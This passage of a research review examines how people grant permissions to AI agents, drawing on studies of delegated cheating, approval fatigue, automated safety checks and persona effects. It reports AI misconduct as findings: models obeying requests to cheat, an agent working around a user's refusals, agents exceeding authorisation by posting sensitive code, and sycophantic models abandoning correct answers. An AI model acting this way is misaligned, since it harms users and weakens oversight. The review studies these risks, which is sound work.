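People do nothing wrong by either keeping or delegating a donation decision. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied a task where responsibility is more uncomfortable because people could earn more by lying. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so honest reports earned about 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 597 and 801 people, and got nearly the same results.

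| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Approximate share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each number | 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

To cheat with rules, a person has to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, they can ask for profit and let the machine produce the false reports. Köbis and colleagues think this makes it easier to cheat while still feeling honest.

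The size of the drop is partly due to how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would be counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%. With the training data, a random choice would count as honest one time in three. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, so the pattern is real, but saying that only 15% were honest makes people seem more dishonest than they were.

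Most users instruct an agent in ordinary language, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, they classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, a share similar to that with rules. Outside raters put the share at 40%. The study found no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from a machine than from a human. But about half of the humans who were asked to cheat fully refused, even though they were paid to comply, while GPT-4 and other older language models overwhelmingly obeyed.

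In the second experiment, participants could choose whether to use the machine. Köbis and colleagues expected the training data and the dial to attract more people, since both make it easier to avoid responsibility. About half delegated whichever method was available. The chance to avoid responsibility changed what people asked the machine to do, but not how many used it. The experiment didn't vary how humanlike the machine seemed, so it can't show whether a persona would make responsibility easier to avoid.

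### Objections to machines making moral decisions

People mostly don't welcome machines that take on moral decisions, according to nine studies in Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). This suggests that people want more than to be rid of responsibility. On a five-point scale, they rated the acceptability of making life-and-death driving decisions at 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program. For parole decisions, they gave a committee 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80. When a doctor and a computer each chose the same risky operation and the patient died, people still found it less acceptable for the computer to have decided, so their objection didn't depend on expecting worse results.

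Bigman and Gray argue that people object partly because machines seem unable to think or feel fully. In the parole study, participants rated CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the committee scored above 3.6 on both. In a mediation analysis, agency accounted for about half of the difference in acceptability and experience for about a tenth. In the surgery study and another about a missile strike, experience accounted for more than agency. But participants in those two studies had read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have made them think more about feelings.

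Mediation results like these don't show that making a machine seem more able to feel would lead people to accept its decisions. When Bigman and Gray tried to increase perceived experience, the aversion didn't shrink. Limiting the machine to advice did help. Giving it greater expertise also helped, but only when they made the advantage very obvious. A warm manner may not be enough even for an adviser. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which trust depended on how well the AI's style suited the severity of the situation and on the ethical choice it made.

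This aversion is compatible with Hüholt's results because the two sets of experiments tested different things. Bigman and Gray asked onlookers whether a machine should decide, usually in place of an expert such as a doctor or a colonel. Hüholt gave people a decision of their own, and the human alternative was a stranger with no special knowledge. Even in Hüholt's experiments, people rated the AI's moral ability below the middle of the scale. A person can think that machines shouldn't make moral decisions and still be glad to hand over a difficult one.

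### From shared blame to wider permissions

None of these experiments shows that people grant wider permissions because they expect an agent to share the blame. The donation and die-roll studies come closest, but in both, participants handed over one small, well-defined task. They didn't grant ongoing permissions, and they wouldn't have to justify their decision to colleagues if something went wrong.

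It isn't clear whether fear of blame would make people more or less willing to grant a standing permission. A manager who has to approve every email will have approved the one to the wrong Sam, whereas auto-approval would have made it easier to blame the dot. But the manager would also have chosen auto-approval, and an employer could reasonably say that this was the real mistake. Someone who expects the dot to be blamed has a reason to give it more freedom, while someone who expects to be blamed for choosing auto-approval has a reason to keep the prompts on. An experiment could tell some users that they will be held responsible for each action they approve and others that they will be held responsible for the settings they choose, then record which settings each group picks.

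## What decides the permissions people grant to working agents?

Records of agents at work can show which settings people choose when their own files are at stake. The most detailed public records come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and cover Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked before each edit or command by default, but users could permanently allow a type of command or turn the requests off. Anthropic's reports count these choices but don't measure whether users see a mind in the agent.

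### New and experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 past sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

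Anthropic attributes the rise in auto-approval to gradually growing trust, but also notes that approval requests are on by default. A new user who never opens the settings counts as cautious, whatever they think of the agent. The most experienced users are also unusual. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably quit long before that. The figures may therefore exaggerate how much any one person's habits change.

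Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in. That is plausible, but someone who approves every step can refuse a step instead of interrupting, so turning on auto-approval would produce more interruptions even if the user paid no more attention than before. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Such interruptions keep the work on course, but they offer little protection against a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

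Better performance probably explains part of the trend towards giving agents more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the longest turns grew steadily over a similar period, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when new models came out.

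Agents also do more work per instruction for users who know more about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that each instruction led to about 12 actions when the user seemed to be an expert in the task, compared with five for a novice. Across the sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

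This is weak evidence against the idea that people give an agent freedom because they see a mind in it. The theory by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo implies that experts should see less of a mind in the agent, but the expertise here was in the subject of the task, such as accounting, and not in how AI works. An expert may also get more actions from the agent just by writing fuller instructions.

### Single requests and plans

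Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its requests to take single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of requests for single actions. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for single actions at 93%.

Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many people click without reading. The rate alone isn't enough to conclude this, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, and most of it probably is. In the February study, a Claude model classified only 0.8% of about a million actions as irreversible, although those actions came from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

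The contrast with plans is more informative, but people usually don't reject a plan for safety reasons. They may send it back because they prefer another approach, while few people have a preferred alternative to a command that lists the files in a folder. Still, the 39% shows that people read what the agent gives them when it concerns what they want done. A general belief about the agent's mind can't explain the contrast, since the same agent writes both the plans and the requests.

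Many users have also granted broader standing permissions than they may realise. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The Python rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all users with such a broad rule could be from 24% to 48%. Someone who adds the Python rule may think they have approved one harmless tool, and they could make that mistake whatever they believe about the agent's mind.

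Users have to take a more deliberate step to switch off the checks altogether, yet 25% of interactive sessions began with them off. One way to do this is an option called "dangerously skip permissions", which means many of these users had at least seen a warning.

Convenience is the most likely reason people give working agents broad permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, describes users who accept the risk of auto-approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on auto-approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effects clear. Reading every request wouldn't always help, because a request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine but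 permits whatever code the file contains. The study collected only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how risky auto-approval is.

### One dangerous command

The best evidence that people approve requests without checking them comes from an experiment Anthropic ran through a research company with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers thought they were in a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

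Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

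Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would have got past both. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but stresses the 11% of commands that the check missed. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic warned at the time that the check was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

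The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it often. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether the researchers randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If they didn't, the later cases may include more people who clicked quickly, because those people would get through more requests.

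Habituation during the session also explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept catching 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. Most of them missed the danger even near the start. As professionals, they may already have had the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that a study wouldn't let them do damage. They also had little reason to protect files that weren't theirs, so people might do better when their own files are at risk.

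Testers might also have stopped reading because they had come to trust the agent. Fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next will be harmless too, so testers could have paid less attention because of what they had learned rather than because they were tired or bored. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A change in perceived mind would be a less plausible explanation for the fall, because testers would have to see much more of a mind in the agent after an hour of approving file edits than they did at the start.

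### What programmers say they consider

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use coding agents how they decide what permissions to grant. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and used the answers to write a survey, which 115 others completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Consideration | What survey respondents said |
| --- | --- |
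| Scope | 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% are more willing when the access has clear limits |
| Risk | 76.6% look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% would never grant full administrator access |
| Fit with the task | 67.3% are less willing when a request doesn't match the task, and 63.6% look more carefully at unexpected requests |
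| Familiarity | 57.0% are more willing when they trust the tool or its maker from experience or reputation, and 33.6% have become less careful over time |
| Fatigue | 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's account of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information |

People seem to apply the sensible criteria of scope, risk and fit when they watch an agent work. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. After each task, the students rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks, such as finding a payment deadline and planning a schedule. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10, and at least 3.80 for the other tasks.

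The agent had sent the email without showing it first. One student had told it to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Sending an email is hard to undo and involves another person, and the study can't show which mattered more. But the same agent did all five tasks, so its persona can't explain the difference. People may see more mind in a system during humanlike tasks, but Hüholt's students saw only slightly more.

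People's reports of their own attention are less reliable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, yet only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The two groups are different, but the large gap suggests many people overestimate how carefully they check. They may also not notice when they stop checking, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that users were often unaware of their lapses in supervising agents.

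The survey's strictest limits may also be hard to keep in practice. For example, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. A programmer loses little by refusing, because a coding agent rarely needs email. A dot would be much less useful without email access, and people who want it to find a receipt may decide differently.

One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" when the agent kept asking for similar things. Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or hurry. For the same reason, an approval rate of 97% is a poor measure of trust. One interviewee trusted the agent without necessarily believing its reports: "I trust the tool, but that doesn't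 mean it does what it claims".

Perceived mind doesn't appear among the considerations. The survey had no question about it, and the researchers took the answer options from recurring themes in the interviews, so it apparently wasn't one of those themes. One interviewee came close to the topic when describing agents that did something alarming. When an agent asked to delete files, this person wanted to know "why do you want to delete this?" and preferred to do any justified deletion by hand. The same person described an agent that kept working after several refusals and seemed to have found a way around them. In these remarks, the interviewee attributed wants to the agent and was also suspicious of it and favoured tighter control. This fits the theory that surprising behaviour makes people look for intentions, and it suggests that perceived agency could sometimes reduce access, but the evidence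 is weak because it comes from one person.

### Sharing data with a simulated assistant

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied permission to share personal data, whereas coding agents mostly ask to change files. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant that would pass their data to tools such as a bank or a travel-booking service. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

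Participants' choices depended heavily on context. They chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Choices also varied within a single subject, such as travel, where participants chose "always share" 43.9% of the time for a calendar but 17.8% for cloud storage, in which the assistant would look for documents such as passport scans.

The researchers listed in advance which data each tool needed, so they could count two kinds of error. Over-permissioning meant sharing data the task didn't need, and under-permissioning meant withholding data it needed. Over-permissioning was much more common. Only 3.0% of participants never over-permissioned, compared with 8.9% who never under-permissioned, and nobody got every decision right.

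The direction of the error depended on how sensitive the data seemed. Participants granted too much access in 88.9% of cases involving the name of an online workspace, which seems harmless, and too little in 46.3% of cases involving a social security number. Some of the withholding may have been reasonable, since the researchers had warned participants that the assistant and its tools might collect too much, and people who doubt a tax program have a good reason not to give it their social security number. The over-sharing is more striking because it happened despite the warnings and despite opening questions about privacy meant to make people more cautious.

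Participants' beliefs about what a task required seem to have strongly affected whether they shared data. When data was unnecessary, they shared it 78% of the time if they thought it was necessary and 38% of the time if they didn't. Wu and colleagues interpret the 78% as a sign that many people believe an agent even when it is wrong. But the figure is based on what participants thought the task needed, and some may have misjudged that without deferring to the agent.

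General attitudes to privacy predicted choices less consistently. People who named travel as a privacy concern chose "always share" in 20.3% of travel decisions, compared with 36.0% for the whole sample. For finance, the two figures were almost the same (22.4% and 22.2%), and for entertainment, concerned people chose it slightly more often than the whole sample. Participants who knew more about AI tools chose "always share" more often. Those who trusted AI more also tended to, but the effect was not strong, so it only weakly supports the link from trust to permission.

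Wu and colleagues also conclude that people grant fewer permissions when an agent makes mistakes. When the assistant asked for some unnecessary data, the share of participants who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. But only five of the 20 questions contained such mistakes, so the fall could be due to participants having fewer chances to choose "always share". The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, despite there being fewer questions. That rise is probably real, but it doesn't show that people became warier of the assistant, because they may simply have been refusing the unnecessary items.

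There is also more direct evidence that performance matters. For example, quiz teams muted agents that had been getting answers wrong. Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy controls for web-browsing agents, also linked their trust to how well the agent completed their tasks, and failures made them suspicious and frustrated.

### Habit, performance and perceived mind

Habit and convenience best explain why people approve requests without reading them and write very broad rules. The risk of an action and how well it fits the task explain much of what they refuse. When an agent performs well, people have a reason to allow it more over time.

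For users who never change their settings, defaults can matter more than any of these. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode uses the automated check instead of asking the user about each action. Users who had chosen another default kept it, but many others would have gone from approving each action to approving almost none without changing their minds about the agent.

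Perceived mind is harder to assess because none of this research measured it alongside permissions. Records of a single product can't show the effect of a persona either, since its users all see much the same one. Similarly, in the simulations, Wu and colleagues told everyone to imagine a personal assistant, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) told all its participants that their job was "like supervising a new assistant". Such wording may encourage people to think of the agent as a person, but it can't explain differences between participants who all read it.

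Perceived mind could still help explain why some people grant more permissions than others. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 46.3% of participants granted permission at nearly the same rate in every area of life, which helped the researchers build a model to predict people's decisions. Either a stable tendency to see minds in machines or a stable dislike of reading permission prompts could contribute to this consistency.

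The nearest thing to a test is a survey about OpenClaw, *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026). People who thought the agent was more intelligent viewed it more favourably, which was associated with a stronger intention to use it. Privacy concerns and perceived risk were associated with distrust and a weaker intention. But perceived intelligence may just mean perceived competence, and intending to use an agent isn't the same as giving it access.

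OpenClaw users rarely focus on persona when they write about their agents. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts by the main value at stake and the part of the agent involved. Fewer than 1% were mainly about the agent's persona or the instructions that define its role. Among posts about what the agent could access, 56% raised values such as security, privacy and control over data.

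Some users were nevertheless giving their agents more and more access. One was working on "getting mine a phone number, and access to a debit card". Ma and colleagues identified this pattern by reading a small sample of posts, so its frequency is unclear. An agent's persona could also have affected these decisions without users mentioning it in their posts, because people may not realise that an agent's manner has influenced them. For example, a user might give an agent a debit card partly because they like how it talks, but explain the decision only by the errands the agent can now run.

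## Do fluent agents with rich personas get more access than their reliability warrants?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Studies offer good evidence that people sometimes give agents too much access. Some participants shared data a task didn't need, and some programmers let an agent run any Python program. But those studies didn't compare a rich persona with a plain one, so a plain agent might have received just as much access.

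### What an experiment would have to show

To test whether persona or fluency affects access, researchers could randomly assign people to equally reliable agents that differ in one of these traits and record the permissions each person grants. A literature search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* comes close to testing this. Its participants followed an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, as it sorted out an inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. One group allowed or denied every action, another answered only when the assistant was unsure, and a third set standing rules in advance. All of them read the same descriptions of the actions, a control that a test of persona would need, but they also had the same assistant, so the study couldn't compare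 personas. Wu and colleagues also recorded permissions and counted the unnecessary ones, but they didn't vary the assistant's character either.

The card game with assistants called Jennifer and Charles is closer to this question in another way, because the right choice was known. Players delegated far too often to the weaker program, but giving it a name didn't increase this. However, a name alone is a very limited persona, and each bad choice cost players only a few cents.

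Making two agents equally reliable is difficult because instructing a model to be warm may also change the mistakes it makes. Researchers could avoid this by scripting the agent's actions, including its errors, and changing only the words that accompany them.

A persona causes excess access only when it leads people to grant permissions whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefit, so measuring excess access also requires estimating both for each permission. If a friendly manner persuades an overcautious user to let a reliable agent file receipts, for example, the added access benefits the user.

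### A worked example

Suppose every action an agent takes saves its user $4 worth of time, but 2% of actions go wrong and each failure costs $500. These values are invented. The expected gain per action, in dollars, is

4 − c − 500 × p × (1 − d)

where p is the failure rate, c is the cost of checking an action, and d is the share of failures that the check catches. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command, 13.6% for people and 89% for an automated check, and assumes that a human review costs $1 and an automated one 5 cents.

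| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Expected harm | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check, if the failure rate were 0.5% | $0 | $2.50 | +$1.50 |
| No check, at the true rate of 2% | $0 | $10.00 | −$6.00 |
| Human review | $1.00 | $8.64 | −$5.64 |
| Automated check | $0.05 | $1.10 | +$2.85 |

A user who thinks the agent fails 0.5% of the time is acting sensibly on a false belief. They expect to gain $150 over 100 unattended actions but will lose $600 on average. They may not discover the mistake quickly, since there is a 36% chance that the first 50 actions will all go well.

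Unattended access breaks even at a failure rate of 0.8%, so a persona changes the decision only if it moves the user's estimate across that threshold. Someone who thinks the agent fails 3% of the time won't grant access because a pleasant voice lowers their estimate to 2.5%, and someone who already estimates 0.5% would have granted it anyway. A persona could shift nearly everyone's estimate a little and still change few permissions, so a small experiment could easily miss the effect on permissions.

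Human review hardly helps here. It costs $1 per action and prevents $1.36 of harm. Reviewers would need to catch 70% of failures for access to be worth granting. Late in a session, when Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands, review would prevent 50 cents of harm for the same $1.

The example's detection rates both come from clearly dangerous commands, and an email to the wrong Sam would probably be harder for a person or a model to spot. Real failures also range from trivial to ruinous, and a user could reasonably refuse a bet that makes money on average if one bad outcome would empty their account. The example also assumes that the automated check never blocks a harmless action, but if a wrongly blocked action lost only its $4, the check would have to block almost three-quarters of harmless actions to cancel out the gain.

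### Long and confident answers

The argument that fluent agents get too much access starts with how people judge a single answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. In the experiments that varied the wording, 179 people saw answers in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers spread these versions evenly across the questions, so answers that sounded surer were no more likely to be right.

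People were more confident in the model's answers when it sounded surer and when its explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) rather than short (24 to 34 words). The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%.

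Steyvers and colleagues also report that people overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions when they saw unaltered explanations. The choice of questions may exaggerate this, because the researchers picked them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the two models got only 50% and 55% right. Someone who knows roughly how accurate a model is on typical questions could look overconfident on a set with so many hard ones. The comparison between long and short explanations doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence.

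Participants had little else to judge by. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they did slightly worse than the model. A user reading an agent's plan for an insurance claim may be in a similar position. A long, assured plan could lower the user's estimate of the failure rate without making failure less likely, which is the mistake in the worked example. But participants judged separate answers from older models, including GPT-3.5, and did not have to decide what a model could do unattended.

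### Warmer models that make more mistakes

A persona could also leave an agent with too much access by making it less reliable, even if users' beliefs about it don't change. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 replies from real conversations with language models and rewrote them to sound warmer while keeping the content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

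The warm models made more errors on all four tasks. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract puts the increase at 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The gap widened to 11 points when the user had stated a false belief and to nearly 12 when the user sounded sad.

Warmth itself seems to cause the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, though less strongly and less consistently. This matters for agents because developers can create a persona through training or instructions.

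Standard tests might not reveal the change. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except for one small model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who checked only those scores could reasonably conclude that the new persona had not made the model worse.

Across the four kinds of question, errors rose by about 60% in relative terms. If an agent's failure rate rose by the same proportion, from 0.7% to 1.12%, unattended access in the worked example would go from a gain of 50 cents per action to a loss of $1.60, without the user changing a setting or an opinion. This is only an illustration, since a wrong answer to a medical question isn't a wrong payment, and nobody has shown that warmth makes agents act less reliably. But if warmth also raises trust a little, as it did when Kadambi and colleagues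 varied it, users could trust an agent more even as it became less reliable.

### Do people prefer an agent that gives in?

An agent that agrees too readily with its user is unreliable. If the user misremembers a deadline, the agent should correct them and not give in if they object. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to study how people react to excessive agreement. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the baseline had no such instructions.

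All four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, but their results differed widely on a test in which a user keeps arguing for a wrong answer. The accurate version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly agreeable version 44.7% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%.

In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week, with one of the versions. People trusted the accurate version less than the baseline (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. If people grant access based on this kind of trust, an agent that gives in could get more access than one that doesn't.

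That conclusion needs some care. The agreeable versions did no better than the baseline on any of these ratings, so there was no sign that extra flattery earned extra trust. But the baseline was already quite agreeable, matching users' stated views on opinion questions 72% to 80% of the time. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants couldn't see that the strongly agreeable version would abandon correct ones. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it.

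### Perceived risk and misplaced approval

Whether people let an agent handle money depends on how much they trust it and how risky that seems. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, 1,256 people asked a financial chatbot how to invest and then rated the risk of following its recommendation. People who found the chatbot more humanlike had more confidence in its competence, and those with more confidence saw less risk. The paper concludes that human-likeness can make users feel safer than they should.

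Across the full data, though, people who found the chatbot more humanlike saw slightly *more* risk, by 0.08 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of human-likeness. This figure combines two opposing associations, whose balance depended on how much people said they knew about finance.

| Self-rated financial knowledge | Link to perceived risk through trust in competence | Remaining direct link |
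| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | −0.09 | +0.04 (could be zero) |
| High | −0.06 | +0.16 |

For people with little knowledge of finance, the two roughly cancel out or slightly favour feeling safer. People who know more tend to be more cautious the more humanlike they think the chatbot is. If this pattern held for permissions, beginners would be the most likely to give a humanlike agent too much access. But these are correlations with how humanlike people found the chatbot. The randomly assigned names, photos and styles had no direct effect on trust, so the study gives little reason to think that adding a persona would lower perceived risk.

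Security specialists are more worried. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" among the ten main risks for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe people approving harmful actions because of "confident, polished explanations". They name an example for six of the ten risks but not for this one, so the entry shows that experts take the problem seriously but not how common it is. The wording also concerns fluency more than persona. People could approve a harmful command with a well-written justification whether or not the agent has a name and a face.

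### Why a persona might make little difference

However, changing an agent's persona has repeatedly failed to change what people do. In the six-country trust game, people gave practically the same amount of money to the most and least humanlike chatbots. Naveed and Fain's participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of policy discussions, with no clear difference between the versions. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

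In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), chatbots based on language models expressed different personalities through their wording and asked people to give to charity. The overall personality made no difference to people's decisions. Participants found pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. But how trustworthy and competent a person found the chatbot did predict that person's donation. So trust can predict behaviour across people even when a design that lowers trust doesn't lower the behaviour. For the same reason, the correlations between perceived human-likeness, trust and risk may not show that changing one would change the others.

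None of these outcomes involves granting an agent permissions. People may donate when a gloomy chatbot asks because they feel sorry for the cause, but that sympathy wouldn't lead them to give it a bank login. Still, the effect of personas keeps disappearing when researchers measure decisions, which is a reason to doubt that personas have a large effect on access.

Anthropic goes further in its February 2026 work on agent autonomy, arguing that users give its models less autonomy than the models could handle. On that view, the usual mistake is giving too little access. This is plausible for many small actions, such as listing the files in a folder, where each approval takes time and prevents no harm. It is weaker as a general claim, because an agent can be capable of a task and still be unsafe to leave alone with it. The agent in the worked example gets 98% of its actions right and still loses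 its user money. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people using its agents more.

Most of Wu and colleagues' participants made both kinds of mistake, so an average across permissions could look about right even when many of the individual grants were wrong.

### Beliefs about accuracy

Both sides of the argument depend on whether a persona changes how accurate people think an agent is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) shows how much that belief matters. In the study, 240 people did three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI system. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day of travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw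 the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more. At the same level of self-confidence, believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate went with about 21% higher odds of delegating. Self-confidence that was 10 points higher went with about 14% lower odds (both calculated from the published coefficients).

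Biswas and colleagues conclude that people rely on AI because of what they believe about it rather than how well it performs. Performance still affected reliance indirectly, by shaping those beliefs. When the researchers left beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted what people expected of it on the next.

Two of their results suggest how excess access could last. One is that people carried expectations from one task to the next, although the tasks had little in common. For every 10 points more accuracy they credited the AI with at the end of one task, they expected about 3 points more at the start of the next. An agent that drafts excellent emails may therefore get undeserved credit for reconciling bank statements. A fluent agent would benefit more than most, since its writing is the first thing a user sees.

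People also changed their minds too slowly. After each answer they moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. For example, the user who believes that an agent fails 0.5% of the time might hold that belief as firmly as if they had seen one failure in 200 actions. If the agent then fails twice in 100 more actions, the estimate under Bayes' rule becomes three failures in 300, or 1%. That is above the break-even rate of 0.8%, so the user should end unattended access. A user who moves only half as far will estimate 0.75% and leave it on.

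This calculation goes beyond the evidence, because participants saw frequent errors and learned about each one immediately. A single $500 loss would probably make more of an impression than a missed grammar mistake. Slow updating also means that a user who starts out too suspicious of a good agent will take longer to grant it useful access.

Biswas and colleagues didn't vary the AI's persona, so they can't say whether it affects how accurate people initially expect the AI to be. That expectation does depend on more than the AI's performance. Before seeing any answers on a task, people expected accuracy to be about 8 points higher for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

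There is direct evidence that fluency has a similar effect, because longer and surer explanations raised people's estimates of accuracy. The evidence on personas mostly suggests no such effect. In the six-country experiment, names, emoji and a friendly manner did not change perceived competence. A fluent agent with no persona may therefore be more likely to get excess access than a charming one that hesitates and gives short answers.

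### How often agents exceed their authority

Reliability includes staying within the limits the user has set, and users have little information about how often agents do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised and built 286 test tasks from them. In one task, a user wants to know why some code won't compile and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the answer, but it also posts a reply from the user's account that contains sensitive code. In every task, the agent was technically able to take such unauthorised actions but could finish without them.

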